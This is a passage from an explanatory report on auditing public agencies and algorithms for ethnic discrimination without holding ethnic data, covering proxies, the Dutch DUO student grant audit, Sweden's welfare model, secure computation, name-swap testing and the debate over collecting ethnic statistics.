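An auditor can either set a threshold and count everyone whose probability is above it as a member of the minority, or use the probabilities as weights, so that a claimant with a probability of 74% counts as 0.74 of a minority claimant and 0.26 of a non-minority claimant. Chen, Kallus and colleagues compared these approaches in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), using simulations and data on American mortgage applications, with location as the proxy for race. Thresholds generally exaggerated the disparity, by an amount that varied strongly with the threshold, whereas weighting tended to understate it.

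The benefits example shows how both errors arise. Suppose the auditor has only addresses and knows that the minority makes up 52% of claimants in the listed districts and 9.3% elsewhere. A 50% threshold counts everyone in the listed districts as minority and nobody elsewhere. If the office selects people purely by district, flagging 25% in the listed districts and 5% elsewhere, the threshold method gives a gap of 20 percentage points. Weighting gives the correct gap of 10 points because it assigns 52% of the flags in the listed districts to the minority, which is the true share.

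Now suppose that the district plays no part. Officials react to claimants' names and flag 18% of the minority and 8% of the others in every district. The overall rate is then 13.2% in the listed districts and 8.9% elsewhere, and both methods miss most of the gap:

| How the office selects claimants | True gap | Threshold of 50% | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| By district only | 10 points | 20 points | 10 points |
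| By name, equally in every district | 10 points | 4.3 points | 2.1 points |

Chen and colleagues proved that the error from weighting depends on whether decisions still differ by race among people with the same proxy values. If minority claimants are investigated more often than neighbours from other groups, a method based on addresses wrongly attributes some of the minority's investigations to those neighbours. An auditor who relies on addresses is therefore good at finding discrimination that works through addresses but may overlook an official who discriminates openly. Adding surnames should reduce the problem, but only to the extent that surnames distinguish the groups.

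### What the data cannot rule out

An auditor can calculate the smallest and largest gaps compatible with the data instead of a single estimate. Kallus, Mao and Zhou showed how to do this in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2022). Their auditor has two datasets, one linking proxies to decisions and another, such as a census, linking the same proxies to race. They showed that such data generally cannot determine the disparity. More records reduce random error but do not reveal how decisions differed by race among people with the same proxy values.

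In the benefits example, the listed districts contain 1,300 minority claimants, 1,200 others and 625 flags, so either group could account for every flag there. Either group could also account for all 375 flags elsewhere. The true gap could therefore lie anywhere between −12.5 points, if the system flags no minority claimants, and +50, if it flags only minority claimants. The auditor would have the same range without any addresses. The weighted estimate of ten points came entirely from the assumption that the system flags both groups at the same rate within each area.

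A much stronger proxy can narrow the range. In a hypothetical case, a name classifier picks out 1,500 claimants, of whom 1,470 belong to the minority. The system has flagged 267 of these 1,500 people and 733 of the remaining 8,500, who include the other 530 minority claimants. At least 237 of the 267 flags must concern minority claimants, because the classifier picked out only 30 non-minority claimants. The true gap must then be between about 2 and 37 percentage points.

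The upper limit is of little use, but the lower one shows that there is a gap, whatever happened to the people whose names the classifier put in the wrong group. The auditor can raise the lower limit to five points by assuming that the 530 unrecognised minority claimants are at least as likely to face investigation as the average person in their group of 8,500. A respondent who disagrees then has to explain why the system would treat those claimants better than the rest of that group. These limits do not allow for sampling error and depend on correct figures for the classifier's accuracy.

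### Name classifiers in Europe

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) works in the United States because the census publishes figures on race by surname and by neighbourhood. Few EU countries could supply such figures, so a classifier built for France or Germany usually has to predict the country or language a name comes from. Such classifiers are attractive because ethnic data is lacking, but they are hard to test for the same reason. Data protection law still applies to them, since it protects inferred ethnic origin in the same way as recorded ethnic origin.

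Names can be better tested as a proxy in Britain, where the census asks people about their ethnicity. In 2018, Kandt and Longley published Ethnicity Estimator, a classifier based on a comparison of names with people's own answers in the 2011 census of England and Wales. Hafner, Peifer and Hafner audited it and two other classifiers in *Equal accuracy for Andrew and Abubakar* (2023). Ethnicity Estimator's accuracy differed greatly between ethnic groups. The other two, trained on names from Twitter and Wikipedia, were more even across ethnic groups but less even across genders and ages.

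Such differences matter more to an auditor than average accuracy. If a classifier recognises most people of Pakistani descent but few of Caribbean descent, the gap the auditor measures for "minorities" will mainly reflect the treatment of the first group. Better software cannot fully solve this problem, because many families of Caribbean descent have English surnames, a legacy of slavery.

Names also become less reliable indicators of ethnic origin over generations. Coulmont and Simon reported in 2019 that only 23% of the grandchildren of North African immigrants in France had first names that they classed as Arabic or Muslim. Others disputed their classification of ambiguous names. Surnames last longer but usually come from one side of the family, and many people change theirs when they marry.

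The German racism monitor used names more safely, only to choose whom to invite to its survey. Wrong guesses about origin made the survey less efficient but did not put anyone in the wrong group in the results. An auditor who can lawfully question people could likewise use a classifier to reach enough minority respondents without contacting thousands of others.

### Whom each proxy misses

Nationality is often the easiest proxy to obtain and the one that misses the most people, because it puts every citizen in the comparison group. Birthplace includes naturalised immigrants but not their children. Parents' birthplace includes the children but not the grandchildren. The differences are clearest for particular groups:

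| Group | Nationality | Own birthplace | Parents' birthplace | Name | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult refugees from Syria | Until they naturalise | Yes | Yes | Usually | Some |
| French-born grandchildren of Moroccan immigrants | Rarely | No | No | Many | Some |
| Roma citizens whose families have lived in the country for centuries | No | No | No | Some | Those in separate districts |
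| People in Paris who were born in Guadeloupe | No | If coded separately | If coded separately | Few | Some |
| Their children born in Paris | No | No | If coded separately | Few | Some |

Guadeloupe is an overseas department of France, so people born there are French citizens born in France. A comparison between people born in France and people born abroad puts them in the first group, although many are Black and can face the same discrimination as immigrants from West Africa. An auditor can avoid this problem by treating the overseas departments as a separate category, as the CNIL does in its model question for employers. A name classifier would miss most people from Guadeloupe because their surnames are often French.

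Postcode may be the most useful proxy for Roma, as with the mainly Roma district in *CHEZ*. But it misses Roma families who live in mixed neighbourhoods, and many of these families have surnames that are also common among non-Roma, such as Horváth in Slovakia.

Birthplace can also capture the wrong groups. People of European descent born in French Algeria before independence in 1962 count as born abroad, but French statisticians exclude them from the immigrant population because they were French at birth. Combining proxies like this usually helps, although it creates smaller groups, in which individuals are easier to identify.

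An audit that relies on a proxy can reach the wrong conclusion if the system treats the minority members the proxy misses differently from those it identifies. Suppose the 2,000 minority claimants consist of 1,200 immigrants, of whom the system flags 10%, and 800 Roma born in the country, of whom it flags 30%. The rate for the whole minority is still 18%, compared with 8% for the others. But the rate is 9.5% for all claimants born abroad and 10.1% for those born in the country, because the Roma claimants are in the comparison group. An auditor who looked only at birthplace would report a small gap in the opposite direction and would not notice the 30% rate among Roma claimants.

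## Audits carried out without ethnic data in the auditor's hands

An auditor who lacks data on ethnic origin has options besides proxies. A statistics office that already holds such data can do the counting and give the auditor only the totals. Software that has no data on origin can look for groups that a system treats badly. People can state their origin in an encrypted form that nobody can read, and testers can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name. All four methods keep individual ethnic data away from the auditor, but they do not all measure the same thing.

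### How Statistics Netherlands supplied the missing column

In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that more than 95% of the students appealing against decisions by DUO, the student grant agency, had a migration background. DUO did not record students' origin, so it could not check whether it made home visits to students with a migration background more often than to others. The consultancy PwC, working for the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW), compared neighbourhoods by postcode instead. The ministry told parliament in March 2024 that PwC thought it plausible that DUO had checked students from areas with many migrant residents more often than its risk profile would predict. But the postcode comparison could not give a reliable figure for the gap between students with and without a migration background.

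Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, knows where residents and their parents were born. It supplied the missing information in four steps:

1. DUO sent it a file with each student's citizen service number, education, age, distance from the parents' home, risk category, and the results of any selection, home visit and appeal.
2. The statistics office matched the service numbers to its own records of birthplace.
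3. It counted the students by origin in 1,401 groups that the researchers had specified, such as university students in one age band.
4. It returned the totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and left out very small groups.

DUO had hired a Dutch foundation, Algorithm Audit, to examine the checks. The foundation received the tables on 6 May 2024 and never saw an individual student's origin. Its *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* lists the data DUO sent, and its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) gives the results.

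The study compared students of Dutch origin with students who had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or at least one parent were born outside Europe. DUO's system gave each student between 0 and 180 points, with more points for vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. The figures for 2014 were:

| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European background | Likelihood compared with students of Dutch origin |
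|---|---|---|---|
| All grant recipients | 248,650 | 22.0% | |
| High risk according to the system | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Selected by staff for a visit | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 times |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 times |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% | |

DUO staff selected about 3.2% of students with a non-European background and 0.5% of those of Dutch origin. The first rate is about six times the second, but the difference in percentage points is small because DUO visited few students.

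The system contributed to the disparity through two of its three criteria, level of education and distance from parents. Students with a non-European background made up 63% of grant recipients at the lowest levels of vocational education but 13% at universities. They also made up more than 40% of recipients living within a kilometre of their parents, compared with 11% of those living more than 50 kilometres away. The Ministerie van OCW explained that the children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents live closer to their parents on average. The third criterion, age, partly offset the effect of the other two, because students with a non-European background were older on average and the system gave older students fewer points.

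Most of the disparity arose when staff made their selection. Even among students whom the system had classed as high risk, staff selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. An audit of the software alone would have found only the twofold disparity. Staff considered, among other things, whether a student was registered with relatives and how many people lived at the address relative to its size. Algorithm Audit did not investigate which of these practices caused the gap.

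The best argument in DUO's defence is in the last two rows of the table. About 60% of visits to students with a non-European background ended in a finding of misuse, compared with about 17% of visits to everyone else. Algorithm Audit attributes the high number of findings in the first group largely to excessive checking, but that does not explain why a larger share of visits led to a finding. These students may have misused the grant more often, the signs staff looked for may have predicted misuse better among them, or inspectors may have judged them more harshly. The study could not distinguish between these explanations, because the random samples were too small and it could not examine the visits themselves.

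The 2019 results depend heavily on how students are grouped. By then most recipients were vocational students, and the system classed students with a non-European background as high risk 0.9 times as often as students of Dutch origin. This was partly because DUO did not know the addresses of many immigrant students' parents, and the system put those students in a separate "unknown" category. The Dutch-born children of non-European immigrants were still overrepresented among students classed as high risk. Staff also selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

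With only group totals, researchers cannot examine questions they did not think of when they ordered the tables. The totals are also rounded, so a reported 30 can be anything from 25 to 34, which is a large range for a small group. The grandchildren of immigrants count as Dutch in origin, so the study could not show how DUO treated them. The auditor depends on the organisation under investigation to supply a complete file, and Algorithm Audit could not guarantee that DUO's was free of errors. The method also requires a population register that records parents' birthplaces, such as those in the Netherlands and the Nordic countries.

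### What the government did with the results

DUO had replaced risk-based selection of students with random checks in June 2023. In May 2024 the ministry accepted the new figures and said that the distortion appeared even stronger than PwC's work had suggested. Comparing postcodes had probably understated the gap, as weak proxies tend to do. The Dutch data protection authority also concluded that the algorithm had discriminated indirectly. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that students with a Turkish, Moroccan or Antillean background were particularly affected.

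After the government decided to cancel the fines and repayment demands, the Ministerie van OCW accepted in April 2026 that the state was liable, because DUO's decisions had breached both the ban on discrimination and the GDPR. About 12,000 people who were visited but not penalised will receive an offer of €500. About 10,000 who had to pay a fine or return money can choose between €2,000 plus interest and an individual assessment of their losses. The compensation scheme also covers people from pilot projects between 2009 and 2012, if they come forward.

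The ministry expects compensation to cost about €80 million, half of it for administration, and to take until 2030. Matching two sets of records would have cost far less, and DUO could probably have asked for it years earlier.

### Childcare benefits and the Swedish welfare algorithm

The student grant audit followed a much larger Dutch scandal. Over many years, the tax authority's benefits service had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents on childcare benefits as fraudsters and made many of them repay large sums. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Dozens of parents complained of discrimination to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens).

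The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in a written answer that the benefits service had no information on ethnicity or origin and had not actively selected parents on that basis. Officials could, however, see a second nationality in the service's computer system. The government's answer mainly concerns direct discrimination, whereas the Institute examined the effects of the service's working methods.

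The analysis covered all applications from 2014 and 2018. According to DutchNews' *Ethnic minority parents were treated more harshly by tax officials* (2022), in 2014 the service refused automatic payment to people with an ethnic minority background twice as often as to the native Dutch. Nextens, a publisher for tax professionals, reports that parents of foreign origin were eight times as likely to be suspected of fraud. As in the student grant checks, the ratio varies greatly with the stage of the process.

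The Institute concluded that the figures were enough for a presumption of indirect discrimination. The government acknowledged in its response to the Tweede Kamer that the benefits service therefore had the burden of proof in each individual complaint. Every complainant could rely on this one statistical study to establish the presumption, whereas Robin Pocornie had to establish it herself in the exam software case.

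Sweden's Social Insurance Agency uses machine learning to score benefit applicants and select some for investigation. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, working with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, spent three years sending the agency information requests and went to court twice. The agency rejected nearly all the requests, but the reporters eventually obtained an unpublished dataset covering thousands of applicants.

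Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* finds that the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men, although random checks showed that women made no more mistakes in their applications than men. This is strong evidence because the random checks rule out the defence that the agency had good reason to investigate women more often. The DUO study had no random sample large enough for such a comparison.

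The Swedish model also disproportionately flagged people with a foreign background. Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024) describes this group as people who were born abroad or whose parents were, a category close to the Dutch one. Computer Weekly reported that the agency suspended the model after Sweden's data protection authority intervened in 2025.

### Searching for badly treated groups without labels

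Most companies cannot ask a statistics office to match their customers' records. Algorithm Audit has therefore developed a tool that uses no data on origin and looks for groups that a system treats differently from everyone else. Holstege and colleagues tested it on DUO's 2014 data, leaving out the students whose risk was unknown. They could check whether the tool identified the right students because the group totals from Statistics Netherlands were already available.

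The tool uses an existing method called hierarchical bias-aware clustering, which works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses an outcome to compare, here whether the system classed a student as high risk.
2. The tool sets aside 20% of the records for testing and puts the rest into one cluster.
3. It finds the cluster in which the outcome varies most. If a share p of a cluster is high risk, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), which is largest when half the cluster is high risk.
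4. It splits that cluster in two, placing students together if they match on as many characteristics as possible. For DUO, these were education, age and distance.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the clusters reach a minimum size.
6. It assigns the reserved records to the nearest cluster and tests whether the outcomes in each cluster differ from those elsewhere by more than chance would explain.

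The researchers tested the clusters on reserved records because a program that searches through many groups will always find one that looks badly treated, and testing that group on the records used to find it would make a chance result look like a discovery. They also applied a stricter significance threshold because they were testing several clusters.

The tool found three clusters. The researchers then used the group totals to estimate how many students in each had a non-European background:

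| Cluster | Students | High risk | Estimated non-European background | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students living far from their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Mostly students in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | More vocational students and students living near their parents |

The ranking by risk matches the ranking by origin, so the tool pointed to the right part of the student population. Without the statistics office, the auditor would not have had the figures in the fourth column. The auditor would have known that the system treated some vocational students as high risk, but would have had to guess that this might be linked to ethnic origin.

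The clusters also capture only part of the disparity. If students within each cluster had the same chance of a high-risk score whatever their origin, the system would have classed about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the others as high risk. Based on the group totals, the real figures, again without the unknown category, were about 37% and 16%. The clusters therefore account for about 10 of the 21 percentage points between the two groups.

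DUO's scoring system was also an easy test. It used only three criteria, and anyone who read the scoring rules would have seen that vocational students and students living near their parents received more points. The tool produced its result without those rules, which still counts in its favour, but it should be more useful for a system with dozens of inputs. The clusters also depend on the settings. In an earlier run with a different minimum cluster size, the highest-risk cluster had 27,196 students instead of 35,042.

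The tool's most serious limitation is that it can group people only by characteristics in the file. If officials react to names, and the minority and majority otherwise have similar records, the tool will put both in the same clusters and miss the gap. DUO's staff selected students partly by their housing situation, which was not among the tool's inputs. Holstege and colleagues accept that the tool cannot establish unlawful discrimination and present it as a starting point for experts. A firm with no data on origin could use it to identify a criterion worth investigating, or to help justify a small survey under Article 4a.

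### Trusted intermediaries

In the student grant audit, Statistics Netherlands was a trusted intermediary, because it held the data on origin while DUO held the decisions. Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed a more general version of this arrangement in *Fairer Machine Learning in the Real World* (2017). A third party would store data on people's sensitive characteristics, test an organisation's model for discrimination, and possibly help to correct it, without giving the organisation the data.

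The Netherlands is turning the one-off arrangement into a reusable service. In 2025 its economic policy institute, CPB, developed the *Selectiviteitsscan* with Statistics Netherlands and UWV, the agency that pays unemployment benefits. According to the interior ministry's 2026 annex, *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, the tool links UWV's records to data on sex and migration background. UWV can learn about disparities without seeing anyone's origin. The tool can also reveal disparities caused by staff, which were the larger problem at DUO.

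CPB tested the tool on a UWV system for people receiving unemployment benefits and recommended offering the tool to the whole government. The ministry was still working out what this would require. It was also helping to write a Dutch standard for testing profiling algorithms that fall outside the AI Act for bias. The standard could cover simple scoring rules like DUO's.

Private companies have tried intermediaries mainly in the United States. Airbnb had an outside contractor label guests' perceived race from their first names and profile photographs, and analysed anonymised records. In December 2022 it reported that guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of their attempts to book, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. Perceived race suits this analysis because hosts also see only a name and a photograph. In the EU, a company would need an exception to Article 9 of the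 GDPR to have a contractor label its customers this way.

An intermediary also creates a new risk because it may hold sensitive data on the customers of many organisations. A leak or a hostile government could then do more harm than if each organisation held its own small sample. People who distrust the organisation may also distrust its intermediary and refuse to answer.

### Computing with answers that nobody can read

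Encryption can reduce the need to trust one intermediary. In *Blind Justice* (2018), Niki Kilbertus, Veale and colleagues showed how an organisation and a regulator could test a model together without either learning anyone's sensitive characteristics. Their method uses secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result from data that none of them can read alone.

In a simplified version for the invented benefits office, each claimant's answer is 1 if they belong to the minority and 0 if they do not. The claimant's phone or computer splits the answer into two numbers between 0 and 99,999 that add up to the answer after any multiple of 100,000 is subtracted. It sends one number to the office and the other to a regulator.

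| | Answer | Office receives | Regulator receives | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant A | 1 | 73,412 | 26,589 | 100,001 |
| Claimant B | 0 | 20,518 | 79,482 | 100,000 |
| Both together | 1 | 93,930 | 106,071 | 200,001 |

The first number is random, so neither the office nor the regulator can tell from its own number who is in the minority. But when they add their totals and remove the multiples of 100,000, they learn that one of the two claimants belongs to the minority. If all 10,000 claimants took part, the same method would show that the minority makes up 360 of the 1,000 people the system flagged and 2,000 of all claimants. From these totals, the office and the regulator could calculate that the system flagged 18% of the minority and 8% of everyone else.

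In this version, the regulator has to know which claimants the system flagged, but more complex protocols can hide that too. Kilbertus and colleagues also used encrypted data to train models that met a fairness requirement, and to check that a decision came from the model the regulator had approved.

The protection fails if the office and the regulator combine their numbers for individual claimants. It also fails if they calculate a total for just one person, or compare two groups that differ by one person. They therefore need a minimum group size, and may have to add a little random noise to the results. Encryption does not correct for people who refuse to answer or answer falsely. It also makes mistakes harder to find, because nobody can inspect the records.

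Large technology companies have begun to use these techniques. In 2022 Meta announced that it would assess fairness on Instagram by surveying American users about their race on a voluntary basis. An outside survey company would collect the answers, and several institutions would each hold a part that was unreadable by itself. In 2024 researchers at LinkedIn described a system for its American members that combined estimates of race based on surname and address with voluntary answers, secure computation and random noise. Both projects show that a large platform can carry out the calculations, but neither tests whether they satisfy EU law.

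The GDPR still applies when an audit uses encryption, because someone has to ask people about their origin and process the answers. Encryption might help with Article 4a's bar on access by other parties, because a regulator holding half of an encrypted answer cannot read it. No court has decided whether holding that half counts as access.

### Situation testing and the French hiring experiment

Situation testing needs no information about real applicants' origin, because the testers invent the applicants. DARES, the French labour ministry's research department, ran one of the largest French tests from December 2019 to April 2021 with the Institut des politiques publiques, an economic research institute, and ISM Corum, which specialises in such tests. They sent 9,600 fictitious applications, four for each of 2,400 job advertisements in 11 occupations. The applications were of comparable quality,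 but the names suggested a man or a woman of either French or North African origin.

Employers were 31.5% less likely to contact the applicants with North African names than those with French names. The testers assigned the names themselves, so differences in qualifications cannot explain the result. That explanation would be harder to rule out in a survey of real applicants.

The test measures how employers reacted to names at the first stage of recruitment. It does not show who would have got the job, or whether a recruiter or a computer program rejected an application. Because each vacancy received only one set of applications, the test also gives little evidence about any particular employer. Suppose an employer normally replies to 30% of applicants and is 31.5% less likely to reply to those with North African names. Testers would need about 330 applications with each type of name to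 have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the formula used earlier to calculate how many claimants to survey. Few employers advertise enough similar jobs. In February 2020 the French government named seven large companies after an earlier test, and several of them disputed the method.

These limits matter less if an auditor has access to the software. The auditor can take 10,000 CVs, change the name on each and compare the scores within minutes, without wasting a recruiter's time. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) used this method to test three language models that ranked CVs against job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white Americans in 85% of the comparisons. The study used American names and models from 2024, so an auditor in the EU would have to repeat the test with the software an employer uses now and names common among local minorities.

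### What swapping a name misses

If a score changes when only the name changes, the software is responding to the name or to something it infers from it. The test is close to the hypothetical comparison the Directive allows for direct discrimination. It can also reveal discrimination that group totals miss. For example, a system might mark down applicants with Turkish names but favour younger applicants. If the applicants with Turkish names are younger on average, the two effects could cancel out, leaving them with the same success rate as other applicants.

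A test that finds no difference is much weaker evidence. If the invented benefits system selects claimants only by district, flagging 25% in the listed districts and 5% elsewhere, an auditor could change the name in all 10,000 files without changing any score, and would miss the ten-point gap. The campaigners who recalculated the French family benefits score for imaginary claimants faced a similar limit.

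The auditor could change the address as well as the name, but would then have to decide how often. To imitate the real population, they would place 65% of the minority versions of the files in the listed districts and 15% of the others:

- minority: 0.65 × 25% + 0.35 × 5% = 18%
- others: 0.15 × 25% + 0.85 × 5% = 8%

The test now reproduces the true gap, but only because the auditor knew where members of each group live. The figures of 65% and 15% come from data on origin, which the auditor was trying to do without. The same problem arises with schools, languages, gaps in employment and every other characteristic that correlates with origin. Swapping names can therefore support a claim of direct discrimination but cannot show that a system is free of indirect discrimination.

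### Choosing a method

The choice depends on who already has data on origin and on what the auditor needs to prove:

| Method | What it needs | Who holds the data on origin | Legal question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking by a statistics office | The organisation's decisions and a population register that covers origin | The statistics office | Does the practice put a group at a particular disadvantage? |
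| Searching for clusters | The organisation's decisions and the characteristics it records | Nobody | Which criterion deserves investigation? It cannot establish a disadvantage by origin. |
| Trusted intermediary | The organisation's decisions and data on origin from a register, a survey or estimates | The intermediary | Does the practice put a group at a particular disadvantage? |
| Encrypted computation | Truthful answers from a representative group, and at least two parties that do not collude | Nobody in readable form | Does the practice put a group at a particular disadvantage? |
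| Situation testing and paired inputs | Matched applications and a way to submit them | Nobody; the testers invent the applicants | Would the organisation treat the same person differently because of their apparent origin? |

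## Arguments for and against collecting ethnic data

A statistics office, a trusted intermediary or an encrypted survey can keep ethnic data out of an auditor's hands, but each depends on somebody asking people about their origin or recording a proxy for it. Campaigners and international bodies want European states to do this more often. Their main argument runs as follows:

1. Without data on groups, nobody can find out that a rule or system affects them unequally.
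2. Institutions do not correct unequal effects that nobody has found.
3. It is possible to collect the data safely.
4. States should therefore collect ethnic data, or at least allow others to do so.

The argument for collecting ethnic data assumes, without stating it, that measuring a disparity makes correcting it more likely. This assumption needs support, because an institution could measure a disparity and do nothing about it. The strength of the case needed also depends on the type of collection. Letting an employer survey its applicants is much easier to justify than including an ethnic question in a compulsory census.

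### What goes unseen without group data

Complaints are a poor substitute for statistics because few victims make them. According to the European Commission's *Report on the application of Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2026), between 5% and 11% of victims report discrimination, depending on the survey. FRA's *Racism and discrimination create barriers to integration, but most incidents go unreported* (2026), based on a 2022 survey of immigrants and their descendants, found that 54% of respondents had experienced racism. These respondents knew that something had happened to them, but a claimant with an unfair risk score may not know.

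The COVID-19 pandemic tested the first premise. In June 2020 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, described a devastating effect on ethnic minorities in several countries. In a passage de Groot quotes, she added that she expected similar patterns elsewhere but could not be sure, because many places did not collect the data. Britain could check because its statistics office linked death certificates in England and Wales, which did not record ethnicity, to answers from the 2011 census. The office found that Black men were 4.2 times as likely as white men of the same age to die from COVID-19, and 1.9 times as likely after it also allowed for differences such as health and deprivation.

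But Bachelet's list of countries with evidence also included France, which has no official ethnic categories, because INSEE had used birthplace. In March and April 2020, deaths among people born in France were 22% higher than a year earlier. The increase was 48% among people born abroad and 114% among those born in Africa outside the Maghreb. These figures missed the French-born children of immigrants and most people from the overseas departments, but they were enough to alert people to the disparity. The first premise is therefore true if "data on groups" includes proxies, but too strong if it means only ethnic categories.

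### Whether measurement leads to correction

Britain has asked about ethnicity in its census since 1991, and many British employers and public services monitor it. Northern Ireland has a separate system for religious background, which is not ethnic origin but raises many of the same problems. The results are mixed:

| What the authorities measured | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| How much likelier white applicants were than minority applicants to get a health service job in England after shortlisting | 1.57 times (2016) | 1.59 times (2023) |
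| How much likelier minority staff were than white staff to face formal disciplinary proceedings there | 1.56 times (2016) | 1.03 times (2023) |
| How much likelier Black people were than white people to be searched by police in England and Wales | About 4 times (2014–15) | About 9.5 times (2017–18) |
| Catholic share of the monitored workforce in Northern Ireland | About 35% (1990) | About 50% (2021) |

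The first two rows come from a programme that has required health service employers in England to publish yearly comparisons between white and minority staff since 2015. The disciplinary gap almost disappeared, while the appointment gap did not change. One plausible reason is that disciplinary proceedings are easier to change. Managers can be required to complete a checklist before opening a case, and in 2019 the health service set employers a goal of closing the disciplinary gap. Thousands of separate panels decide appointments, and each can give a reason for its choice.

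Police searches are the strongest counterexample to the view that publishing ethnic data reduces disparities. The number of searches roughly halved over those three years after the government told forces to use the power more sparingly, but the ratio of Black to white search rates more than doubled. Forces had by then published ethnic figures for two decades. The figures made the disparity impossible to deny and gave campaigners evidence to cite each year, but did not remove it.

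Northern Ireland went further than requiring publication. Since 1990, all but the smallest employers have had to record whether their workers come from the Protestant or the Catholic community, report the figures every year, and review every three years whether both groups have fair access to jobs. The equality body can require changes. The Catholic share of the workforce rose during this period, but monitoring cannot explain all of the increase, because the Catholic share of the working-age population rose too. Still, this is probably the best evidence that measurement works when employers have to act on the results.

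From 1998, a Dutch law known as the Wet SAMEN required firms with at least 35 employees to record how many came from ethnic minorities, based on their own and their parents' birthplaces, and to publish annual reports. Many firms failed to comply or complained about the paperwork, and the government let the law lapse at the end of 2003.

An organisation can also correct an unfair practice before anyone has measured its effects. In the student grant case, DUO stopped its risk-based selection after press reports, almost a year before the figures from Statistics Netherlands arrived. The figures then supported the decision to compensate students.

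People can disagree about the causes of ethnic disparities even when the data are good. In 2021 a commission appointed by the British government, working largely from official ethnic statistics, concluded that geography, family and social class often explained disparities better than racism did. Its critics used the same statistics to argue the opposite. The second premise therefore supports only the claim that data help where somebody has the duty and the power to respond to them, which is narrower than the claim campaigners usually make.

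### The Dutch population register under occupation

The third premise, that collection can be made safe, faces the most serious objection. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities kept an unusually complete register, with a card for every resident that recorded religion among other details. Officials used it for the ordinary work of running elections and collecting taxes, and churches used it to keep track of their members.

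Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and nearly everyone obeyed. Municipal officials could compare the forms with their own population register cards. Jacob Lentz, the Dutch civil servant in charge of the national inspectorate of population registers, had the results compiled into a central index. He also designed an identity card that was very hard to forge, and Jews had theirs stamped with a "J". About 102,000 of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the country (73%) were killed, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France.

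Historians do not attribute the whole difference in survival to the Dutch population register. The occupiers also ordered Jews to register in Belgium and France, where ordinary official records did not identify them, so a hostile government can compile a list without existing data. Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes also found that survival varied widely between Dutch municipalities, although all of them kept the same kind of cards. The zeal of the local police and the chance to find a hiding place mattered too. The register did make it harder to stay off the list or live under a false name. Evidently for this reason, the Dutch resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry in March 1943, but it destroyed only part of the records.

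Supporters of collection usually reply that equality data need not resemble the card index, because an anonymous survey has no names and an auditor working under Article 4a has to delete the answers. These safeguards address the danger of the card index, but they are less effective against that of a second document from the same period. In 1941 Amsterdam's statistics office drew a map of the city on which each dot stood for ten Jewish residents. The map named nobody, but the occupiers could see from it which streets to close off. Aggregation protects individuals from being picked out, but does much less for a group that lives close together. An office that publishes ethnic totals should consider the size of the areas as well as the number of people in each cell.

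A more recent case supports both sides of the argument. In 2013 Swedish journalists revealed that police in the southern region of Skåne had kept a file on more than 4,000 Roma, including children, many of whom had no link to any crime. Swedish courts later awarded compensation to people who had sued, because the police could give no reason for listing them other than their ethnicity. Sweden has no official ethnic statistics, but its caution about equality data had not stopped the police from making the list. The victims' lawyers, however, did not need statistics to prove that the list was based on ethnicity, and people in the file would find it hard to trust the next official who asked about their origin.

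Dutch and Nordic population registers and French social security numbers record birthplace, so a government that wanted to find people of Moroccan or Somali descent could start there even if it had refused to collect ethnic data. A small survey that the auditor soon deletes would add little danger for these groups, but much more for Roma, Sinti and Jewish citizens, whom birthplace does not identify. This difference helps to explain why the Central Council of German Sinti and Roma opposes official records while several Black organisations want surveys.

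### Whether counting hardens the groups

In France, republican critics of ethnic statistics argue that official categories deepen the divisions they describe. There is some evidence for this. In 2017 the political scientists Evan Lieberman and Prerna Singh published a study of censuses around the world over two centuries. They found that countries that counted ethnic groups were more likely to experience violent ethnic conflict. It is hard to tell which caused which, since a state may start counting groups because they are already in conflict. In many of these countries the count also decided how much land, money or political power each group received, which a fairness audit does not do.

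British census categories for ethnicity have changed since 1991. The 2001 census added "mixed" groups, the 2011 census added "Arab" and "Gypsy or Irish Traveller", and the 2021 census added "Roma". People from these groups had asked for several of the changes. This suggests that categories can follow how people see themselves, but it also means that groups compete for their own category and some do not get one.

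Self-identification is the standard safeguard. People choose their own description, may choose more than one, and may leave the question blank. Their answers may not match how others treat them, as the German debate over racist "attributions" made clear. In Northern Ireland, if a worker does not say which community they come from, the employer can work it out from other written information, such as the school they attended. This gives nearly complete figures, but it assigns people to a group they declined to name. An EU employer that did the same with ethnic origin would be inferring special category data. It would also be abandoning self-identification, the principle that makes many minority organisations willing to support collection.

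### Would people answer?

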